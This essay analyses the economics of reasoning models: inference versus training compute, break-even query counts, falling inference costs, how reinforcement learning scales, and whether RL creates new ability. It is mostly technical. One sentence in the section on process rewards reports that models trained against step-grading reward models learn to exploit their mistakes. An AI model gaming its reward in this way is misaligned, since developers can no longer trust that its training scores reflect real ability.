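The value of extra thinking also varies between models. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of generated reasoning problems, tested different reasoning budgets on its easier tasks. GPT-5-nano, a small model, rose from 52% at the minimal setting to 96% at the high one. GPT-5 and o3 gained at most three points, since they scored about 97% at every setting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90% to 88%. The estimated benefit of longer thinking on these tasks would therefore be very large for GPT-5-nano and very small for GPT-5, though much of that difference arises because GPT-5 had almost no room to improve.

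### Trading training compute for inference compute

Before reasoning models existed, developers could already trade training compute for inference compute. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated the exchange rates for several ways of doing this. They expected that using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer could generally reduce the training compute needed for the same performance by about a factor of 10.

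The rate at which extra inference can replace training varies with the task. The programming system AlphaCode could generate many programs and submit ten of them, which saved a factor of 10 in training for about 30 times as much inference. If a system can easily check every attempt, as with code that has to pass automatic tests, it can keep trying until something works. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a million times as much inference could then replace a thousandfold increase in training. They had low confidence in that figure because it extrapolates far beyond the data. Similar results for school and competition mathematics levelled off.

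The trade between training and inference compute also has limits. In the board game Hex, searching through more moves could make up for less training, but not once the program approached perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for chain-of-thought prompting because, at the time, a model either used it or didn't. Reasoning models later made the amount of thinking adjustable.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a rough idea of how much extra inference compute now substitutes for a tenfold increase in training compute. A developer who trains compute-optimally divides such an increase about equally between parameters and training tokens, so a model that matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning training would have about 3.2 times the parameters and use 3.2 times the compute per token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were 20 to 60 times as long as its predecessor's. If the two Claude models are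 the same size, each answer took between 6 and 19 times the compute that the larger model would have needed for a short one. That is at or slightly below the low end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range for a tenfold saving in training compute. The comparison is loose because it combines an average token count with an uncertain CEG, but it suggests that reasoning training let developers make the same saving with somewhat less extra inference compute than before, on tasks where nobody needs to check the attempts.

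In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the rule on newer models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about 10²⁴ FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens for the benchmark, while models with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. The essay gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Each figure averages the ten best models in its band, whatever their age or developer, so the comparison can check little more than the rough size of the rate.

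The essay also found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every half-year it examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. More thinking can replace some training, but only up to a point on these benchmarks.

### A break-even case

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on how many questions a model will answer. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, which costs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. Its developer wants the improvement that corresponds to a CEG of 10, and can get it in either of two ways:

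- Give the model reasoning training. It then writes 11,000 tokens per answer where it used to write 1,000.
- Pretrain a plain model with ten times the compute. This takes 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP more and produces a model with about 316 billion parameters, which still writes 1,000 tokens per answer.

At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the costs per answer are

reasoning model: 2 × 10¹¹ × 11,000 = 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

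larger model: 2 × (3.16 × 10¹¹) × 1,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The larger model saves about 1.57 × 10¹⁵ FLOP on every answer. It has paid back its extra training after

5.4 × 10²⁵ / 1.57 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 34 billion queries.

(Reasoning training has a cost of its own, but even at 20% of the original pretraining compute it would move the break-even point by only about 2%.)

A laboratory that wants one very capable system for a limited amount of work would never run 34 billion queries. Running the reasoning model on a million research problems would take 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of the extra pretraining. Even if the model thought a thousand times longer about each problem, it would use only 4% of the compute needed for the larger run. Reasoning is clearly the better choice for this laboratory, as long as further thinking keeps improving the answers.

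A mass product is another matter. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine a service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day. Such a service reaches 34 billion queries in 115 days, and sooner if the reasoning model writes more:

| Tokens per answer, reasoning model | Queries until the larger model is cheaper | Time at 300 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | never | never |
| 11,000 | 34 billion | 115 days |
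| 20,000 | 16 billion | 53 days |
| 60,000 | 4.8 billion | 16 days |

The first row has no break-even point because the larger model uses 3.2 times as much compute per token. A reasoning model that writes only three times as many tokens takes less compute both to train and to run.

The break-even point also depends on the size of the gain. With a CEG of 100 and 11,000 tokens per answer, the plain alternative would need ten times the parameters. Each of its answers would take only slightly less compute than the reasoning model's, so the break-even point would rise to about 3 trillion queries, or 27 years at the same rate of use. On tasks where reasoning training helps most, no realistic number of users would justify the larger model. With a CEG of 3.2, the break-even point falls to about 7 billion queries.

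Real products can also avoid the choice by varying how long the model thinks. If one question in ten needs the full 11,000 tokens and the others need 1,000, the average is 2,000 tokens and the reasoning model is always cheaper. This is a strong reason to sell models with adjustable thinking. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep inference-heavy versions for internal use or a few customers. By 2026 developers were selling reasoning models to the public, alongside quick versions.

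The example leaves out some costs. Chips usually do less useful work per second when they generate text than when they train on it, so the break-even point would come earlier if measured in dollars. A developer with a mass product would also train a smaller model for longer, instead of training the larger one compute-optimally, to make each answer cheaper. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that about 16 times the training compute can cut the cost of each answer by a factor of five. Developers seem to have moved this way, since Ruiloba Portilla found that models shrank by about 40% a year relative to their compute-optimal size.

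### How long the extra cost lasts

The break-even case assumes that the cost of an answer stays constant, and critics of Ord think this assumption undermines the worry about inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with him that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. In its main example, o4-mini at high effort generated around 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score.

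That is nearly nine times fewer tokens in eight months. Each GPT-5.2 token costs more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. It attributes the decline to models learning to reason more concisely, smaller models learning from the reasoning of larger ones, better serving software and cheaper chips. It also warns that models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so costs may fall more slowly for real work.

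Cheaper chips and better serving software don't close the gap in the break-even case, because they would also reduce the larger plain model's running cost. Only shorter chains of thought help the reasoning model in particular. The FrontierMath token counts are the most direct evidence that these chains have become shorter, but GPT-5.2 was also a newer and more capable model than o4-mini, so the drop in tokens doesn't measure conciseness alone.

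Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give a more systematic estimate in *The Price of Progress*. For models on the market between April 2024 and November 2025, they calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. Among the models that offered the best score at their price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and about 12 a year on Mock AIME. When they used only open-weight models, whose prices competition should keep near cost, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. They attribute this remaining fall to better algorithms in a broad sense.

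Estimates of this kind vary a lot. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The weighted average was a factor of about 32,000, but leaving out a single score level reduced it to 27. The higher average was due to o1, which was so expensive to run that almost any later model with the same score looks like an enormous saving.

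The cost of reaching a fixed score can fall even as the cost of running the best model rises. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because each new record took a larger model or more thinking. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant cut the yearly improvement in log-odds from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. On Mock AIME, the same adjustment cut it only from 2.6 to 2.2.

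This reverses Ord's ordering, in which longer answers mattered most on Mock AIME and least on GPQA Diamond. The two results are compatible because Ord compares settings of one model, while Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues follow many models over time. On Mock AIME, thinking longer helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet greatly, but later models soon reached the same scores for much less money. In Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' data, models that cost about $0.10 to test matched the $1.00 models of three months earlier, so the high cost of relying on long answers was temporary on this benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed budget have levelled off, and Ord's concern looks better founded there.

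#### Longer tasks and longer thinking

Costs may also rise because models take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a model costs $2 to run on a job that takes a person one hour, and its successor costs $8 on a job that takes four hours, the cost has quadrupled but the fraction hasn't changed. If the successor cost $8 on the one-hour job, that would be the worrying kind of inference scaling, because costs can't keep rising that way for long before a person is cheaper.

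The AI safety organization Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the harmless kind, with some exceptions such as the work on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. The UK's AI Security Institute provides some support. It found that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

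Ord describes the test similarly. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, they remain as competitive with people as before, but if their costs grow faster, they become less competitive. The distinction doesn't affect his result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because both Claude models answered the same MATH and GPQA questions. The extra tokens were therefore extra compute for the same work.

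Company accounts suggest that inference was a large expense in 2025 but not yet the largest use of compute. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* reports that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference compute that year and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. The gap was wider at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Research compute includes experiments as well as final training runs, so these figures don't show how much any one model cost to train and serve.

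### Comparing models at equal inference

A fairer CEG would compare the two models at the same inference compute per question and measure how much more pretraining the plain model would need to match the reasoning model. Inference compute should be measured in FLOP rather than tokens, since a large model uses more compute per token than a small one. Each model should also be allowed to use that compute in the way that works best for it. A plain model may do best with many short attempts and a vote, and a reasoning model with one long attempt.

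The choice of token budget can still determine which method looks better. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared reasoning models with and without their thinking stage at matched token counts. Below about 3,000 tokens, skipping the thinking generally gave better results. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results when the model had one attempt at each problem, but skipping it was better when the model had two or more attempts and needed only one correct answer. On LiveCodeBench, however, thinking helped even at low budgets with one attempt.

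It is therefore better to publish a curve of score against tokens for each model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, does this for seven benchmarks, counting all the tokens a model consumes and marking where each curve levels off. Larger token budgets helped substantially, but the benefit differed sharply between benchmarks. The paper cautions that a flat curve may reflect the tools and procedure the researchers chose.

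The horizontal axis should show the number of tokens the model actually used. In *ReasonLab*, models on the medium setting used only 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed, so the official limit is a poor measure of actual use.

Estimating a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) also requires curves for the plain model, including one for repeated attempts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord explains that brute-force sampling also produces a nearly straight line when the tokens are on a logarithmic scale. A steadily rising line for a reasoning model therefore doesn't show that its thinking works better than many quick guesses. The distance between the two curves would show this at every budget, and a developer could convert that distance into pretraining compute with the same fitted curve that Ho and Berg used. Ord points out that people inside the leading companies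 could easily run this comparison because they have both the reasoning model and its base model.

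## How far reinforcement learning can extend the gain

A developer can improve a model with a better method, which gives more capability for the same compute, or by spending more compute on a method it already has. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning training combines the two, because the standard formula leaves out the compute that the technique itself uses. Dividing by the growth in total training compute corrects for this:

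efficiency gain = CEG / (1 + RL compute / pretraining compute),

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. If a model has a CEG of 10 and RL adds 20% to its training compute, the efficiency gain is 10/1.2, or 8.3. If RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the efficiency gain is 5. If it takes nine times as much, the gain is 1, and the developer would have done equally well by putting all the compute into pretraining.

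The correction was small for o1 because OpenAI did not use much more compute to train o1 than to train GPT-4o, according to Ho and Berg of Epoch AI. Later models were trained with far more RL.

The correction is also larger when measured in money than in FLOP. Much of RL is generating text, which uses chips less fully than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15% to 35%. At the midpoints, an RL FLOP costs twice as much as a pretraining FLOP. An RL stage with as many FLOP as pretraining would then triple the total training cost and reduce a CEG of 10 to 3.3.

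### The growth of RL compute

Estimates of RL compute as a share of pretraining compute differ by a factor of ten for DeepSeek's first reasoning models. Josh You's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *How far can reasoning models scale*, puts R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's own figure for R1-Zero of 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. Counting R1-Zero's tokens, as in the earlier calculation, gives at most 1.9% of the pretraining FLOP.

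The figures of 3.75% and 1.9% are compatible, since RL gets about half as many FLOP out of each GPU-hour. The 20% figure is hard to reconcile with them. It is based on the assumption that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as R1-Zero could have generated within its length limits. To make up the difference, R1's own rounds of RL would have to have been many times larger than the whole R1-Zero run, so R1's share was probably a few per cent. The dollar figures differ in the same direction. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* gives about $1 million for R1's RL stage, while 100,000 GPU-hours at $2 each come to $200,000.

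Other developers used even less. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. Both models had first been trained on reasoning written by other models, so these figures don't show how much RL a model needs without that training.

A chart from OpenAI's o3 launch shows that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. Epoch AI interprets this as RL compute, because the chart also shows an early version of o1 that scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were its total training compute, the model could hardly have solved any of those problems. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

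Growth of tenfold every few months can't last once RL is a large part of the budget. Multiplying RL compute by ten raises the total by only 9% if RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL starts equal to pretraining. Josh You therefore forecast that RL would reach the limit set by developers' overall training budgets by 2026 and then slow to the budgets' own growth rate, about fourfold a year. The forecast started from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP and a frontier of somewhat over 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap that growth of tenfold every four months would close in about nine months. If R1's true figure was ten times lower, closing the gap would take only four months longer.

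Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article on the blog of the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute for the RL of its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model. The article makes the same claim about frontier laboratories in general. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published RL's share of training compute for any of their 2026 models, so it is likely but unconfirmed that RL and pretraining compute have converged at the largest developers.

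#### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Every GPT model up to GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 probably used less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the returns to post-training. Most earlier models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For example, a developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. If reasoning methods cut the pretraining needed for the same performance by a factor of ten, the developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the original cost.

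OpenAI could in principle have applied the same training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. RL on a larger model needs more compute per experiment and more good problems to train on, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, to release something. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

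SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* states that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If it is true, post-training accounts for the whole rise from GPT-4o's 129.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to GPT-5's 150. At the earlier rate of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that rise is equivalent to a CEG of about 170, with a range of 75 to 1,300 because the rate is uncertain.

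A CEG of 170 wouldn't show that OpenAI's methods had improved sixfold since o1, whose CEG on the index was 28, because OpenAI was also using much more RL by then. While RL is still a small part of total compute, a developer can raise the efficiency gain just by using more RL, without any new ideas. How long that continues depends on how performance scales with RL compute.

### Ceilings and speed

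Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, ran the largest public study of that curve. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its success on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They describe the success rate R after RL compute C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the rate rises with compute. In the group's best recipe, called ScaleRL, B was about 2. With that value, a model has made 10% of its possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so most of the gain comes within a thirtyfold range of compute.

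To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000. The model's performance closely matched the prediction. The prediction was also close for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, when they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

They also varied the details of the training one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
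|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | from 0.52 to 0.61 | not the main effect |
| A newer loss function (CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO) | much higher | CISPO also faster in a later test |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | higher | slower at first |
| More problems in each batch | higher | slower at first |
| A larger model (Scout) | much higher | passed the small model with a sixth of its RL compute |
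| Generating answers continuously while the model trains | about the same | much faster |
| A different way of scaling the advantages | about the same | little difference |
| More answers per problem, with the batch size fixed | about the same | about the same |

Small batches and short answers perform better early in training but worse later, so a developer who compares methods on short runs can choose the wrong one.

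The distinction between ceiling and speed is less firm than it looks in the table. When Khatri and colleagues started from the complete recipe and undid one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, even those with the older loss function or the less precise arithmetic. The changes mainly affected speed. A fix that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore do little for a strong one. Ceilings also varied by about 0.02 across three repeats of the same run, so differences that small are not meaningful.

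A ceiling would also limit the CEG. A hypothetical model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 80% and reaches the midpoint between them when RL compute is 5% of pretraining compute. B is 1, so the rise is more gradual than in ScaleRL. The log-odds of plain models rise by 1.386 for each tenfold increase in compute, as on the steeper curve used earlier.

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining | Score | CEG | Efficiency gain after counting RL compute |
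|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 55% | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 75% | 26 | 18 |
| 500% | 80% | 39 | 6.5 |

The CEG keeps rising towards a limit of 41, but the efficiency gain peaks and then falls, because the additional RL uses compute while barely changing the score. Judging by the uncorrected CEG would make the last row look best.

It is hard to tell in advance whether real models are near such a limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both matched the data almost perfectly over the range used for fitting. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. The plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Khatri and colleagues' predictions also extended only two or three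 times beyond the data they fitted.

Their ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. They increased compute by repeating the same problems, so a developer with fresh problems might reach a higher score. They do not establish how the ceiling depends on pretraining compute, which anyone would need to know to convert their curves into a CEG.

### Ord's exchange rate

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord tried to measure the value of RL compute from OpenAI's published charts. One chart from the launch of o1 shows its AIME score rising from about 20% to 80% as inference compute grows a hundredfold. In the companion chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. That slope is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. The o3 chart is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as RL compute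 grows by a factor of 10,000.

To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses the estimate that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference does, the same improvement would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. In other words,

equivalent growth in pretraining = (growth in RL compute)^(1/3),

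and ten times the RL is worth only 2.2 times the pretraining. The cheap early gains were possible, on this account, because RL began from almost nothing. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by half a million, which no developer could pay for.

The exponent of 1/3 combines two rough estimates. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. With that range, the exponent lies between 1/4 and 1/2.

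In the discussion *How well does RL scale*, one commenter objected to part of Ord's explanation. Ord had linked RL's poor scaling to its right-or-wrong reward, which provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as text prediction. The commenter argued that a constant handicap would shift the scaling curve to the right without flattening it, and that the curve would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on. The commenter thought this does happen, mainly because the model's answers get longer while each still earns a single reward, but also because the model begins to overfit its training problems. More and better problems would reduce the overfitting. The commenter guessed an exponent between 1/2 and 2/3.

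Ord accepted the point about the slope. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps, or about one token per step. If compute per step grows in this way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, and a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. Ord estimated that this would halve the slope and explain part of the shortfall.

Epoch AI was much more optimistic about the same period, writing that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. The exponent would then be 1 or more. These views lead to different advice on how to divide a budget. If the exponent is a, the next FLOP does more good in RL than in pretraining as long as RL compute is below a times pretraining compute:

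| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Ten times the RL is worth | RL is the better use of extra compute up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1/3 | 2.2× pretraining | a third of pretraining compute |
| The commenter | 1/2 to 2/3 | 3.2× to 4.6× | half to two-thirds |
| Epoch AI's statement about tripling | at least 1 | at least 10× | at least equal compute |

ECI scores allow a crude check on the exponent. o1 scores 142.7 and GPT-5 scores 150, a rise equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 6. OpenAI's chart shows o3 using ten times o1's RL compute, and Ord infers another factor of ten for GPT-5 from the number of tokens each model needs to reach a given score. If a hundredfold increase in RL compute produces a gain equivalent to a factor of 6, the exponent is 0.4, or between 0.33 and 0.55 with the other conversion rates. This favours the lower exponents. GPT-5 surely had other improvements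 too, so RL compute may account for less of the gain than this calculation assumes. OpenAI has never confirmed the hundredfold increase.

Some commenters also objected to the conversion itself, arguing that more training raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. In their view, GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 however long it ran, so no amount of inference is equivalent to the difference. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking productive and sees that as its main benefit. The objection seems right for hard tasks, because we can't use a rate that holds between 20% and 80% on AIME to estimate what RL is worth on problems that the earlier model can't solve at all.

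Epoch AI replied in 2026 that there is little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues make such a gain in efficiency plausible, since changing the precision of a single layer was enough to change the performance ceiling. Ord's slope describes the methods OpenAI was using in 2024 and early 2025.

Ord also became slightly less pessimistic. In his original essay, from October 2025, he expected one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the revised version a month later, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

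### Whether RL creates ability

How much a model can gain from more RL also depends on whether RL teaches it new ways to solve problems or makes it more reliable at using the abilities it already has.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average usually fails at k = 1 but almost certainly succeeds at k = 1,000. The researchers compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after RL on mathematics, and ran similar comparisons on programming and problems with images.

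With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models scored higher than the base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During RL training, the score with one attempt rose while the score with 256 attempts fell.

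A made-up test shows how both can happen at once. It has 60 moderate problems, which the base model solves in 30% of attempts, and 40 hard ones, which it solves in 2%. RL raises the success rate to 80% on moderate problems but lowers it to 0.2% on hard ones, because successes on hard problems are too rare for the training to reinforce. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

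| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL | CEG of the RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 48% | 10 |
| 8 | 63% | 61% | 0.9 |
| 128 | 97% | 69% | 0.01 |

The last column again assumes that plain models' log-odds rise by 1.386 for each tenfold increase in compute, whatever the number of attempts. On that assumption, the same training has the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by ten for someone who takes the first answer, but as removing 99% of pretraining compute for someone who can check 128 answers. The real differences were smaller. A drop of 9 points near the middle of the scale corresponds to a CEG of about 0.5.

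Nearly all published CEGs for reasoning models use k = 1. This is the right choice for most purposes, because a user who asks a question wants one good answer and usually can't pick the correct one out of 128. The large-k figure is also useful in practice when a program can check every attempt, as in some coding and mathematical work.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, since a model that tries often enough can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. They read each model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. In programming, a guess would rarely pass all the tests. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model already assigned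 a reasonable probability to the solutions that the RL-trained model wrote. Distillation, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve, because the teacher supplied reasoning that the student lacked.

An Interconnects essay had taken a similar view of RL on other grounds. One project improved a model's mathematics by supervised training on up to 14 million examples, and RL on a few thousand problems can do better. The essay argues that a few thousand problems could hardly teach that much mathematics, and that most of the ability must therefore have come from pretraining, though it concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

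#### Evidence that RL can go further

The models that Yue and colleagues tested came from short public training runs, many of them on two sets of school and competition problems. Longer training may give different results. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, the trained model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities and came close to larger models on some benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise claims that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model when a curriculum controls which problems the model sees as it improves.

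A curriculum might help by training skills separately before combining them. Suppose a problem requires two skills and the base model manages each of them 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so RL with 16 attempts per problem would almost never sample a correct solution to reinforce. If the model first practises each skill separately until it succeeds 90% of the time, it will solve the problem in 81% of attempts. Because the base model could already solve it occasionally, one could argue that RL made an existing ability more reliable rather than creating a new one. With five such skills, the base model would need about ten billion attempts, and that distinction would have no practical meaning.

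Clay and colleagues tested how the base model affects RL by changing it before RL began. They trained some copies to produce a target answer more often and others to avoid it. With a right-or-wrong reward, the copies that favored the answer learned quickly, and those that avoided it didn't learn at all. They found the same obstacle with a single AIME problem as with their film quotation. They conclude that the limit comes from the sparse reward, since accurate partial credit can overcome it. They could give accurate partial credit because they knew the solution to the one problem they were training on.

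In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) formalize this limit, which they call the base model barrier. In their simplified model, an answer consists of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities, and only one answer is correct. The base model gives that answer with probability α. If α is not too small, the number of attempts RL needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance, α is k^(−N), and the number of attempts may grow exponentially with N. No other algorithm that learns only from the final result can do much better in the worst case.

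With 10 possibilities per token and 20 tokens, for example, a random answer is right once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a checker confirmed each token before the model moved to the next, about ten guesses per token would be enough, or 200 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that these step-by-step rewards, called process rewards, remove the exponential growth in attempts.

The theorem assumes that training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, whereas real RL changes the whole network, and practice on one problem may alter how the model represents others. The worst case may also be far from typical. Still, in both the theory and the experiments, RL fails when the base model almost never succeeds and the reward gives no credit for partial progress.

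Process rewards are also difficult to use at scale. A model that grades individual steps can make mistakes, and the model being trained may learn to exploit them over a long run, as DeepSeek found with other reward models. Programs that check formal proofs or test parts of a piece of software might give reliable partial credit, but only for some kinds of work.

The evidence suggests that short runs with right-or-wrong rewards mainly make existing abilities reliable, but that RL can extend what a model can do in practice when it has a suitable sequence of problems or trustworthy partial credit. Frontier developers have not disclosed how much they use either, and the experiments behind both findings used models far smaller than theirs.

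### What further growth depends on

If RL mostly makes existing ability reliable, it can at best raise a model's score on one attempt to the base model's score over many. Yue and colleagues measured the remaining room by comparing the RL-trained model's score on one attempt with the base model's score over 256. The gap was large for all six RL algorithms they tried, so even on their view better methods could bring substantial gains. Once RL had closed that gap, further progress would need a better base model. RL would then multiply the value of each new pretraining run by a roughly constant factor, and adding more RL compute would do little.

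If RL can add ability, developers have a second way to turn compute into capability, one that could keep working after they run out of good text for pretraining. The constraint would then be the supply of tasks that are hard enough to teach something, varied enough to be useful and possible to check. Josh You considered a shortage of such tasks a serious risk to further scaling. Some participants in the discussion of Ord's essay still expected RL to take most of the training compute, because certain skills can't be learned from existing text.

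Better pretraining helps in either case. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the larger model had a much higher ceiling and needed less RL to overtake the smaller one. A stronger base model also solves more problems at least some of the time, which gives RL more successes to reinforce.

The yearly gain from scaling RL will probably fall whether Ord or the commenter is right. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year, which by Ord's exponent is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If it grows fourfold a year, in line with overall training budgets, the equivalent increase is a factor of 1.6. Under the commenter's higher exponents, the same slowdown reduces the yearly gain from a factor of 32–100 to a factor of 2–2.5. Only better RL methods or better base models could make up the difference.

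## Whether post-training belongs in estimates of algorithmic progress

Better RL methods and better base models both reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so both count as algorithmic progress. But the best-known estimate of the yearly rate covers only pretraining, while several newer estimates include part of the gain from post-training but little of its compute. A forecaster who doesn't check what an estimate covers can leave post-training out or count it twice.

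### What the published rates measure

The familiar figure of 3× a year comes from Epoch AI's 2024 pretraining study, which estimated that the required compute halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The original margin of error, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. In 2026, Epoch AI reported that a recalculation with updated data widened this range to between 1.5× and 64×.

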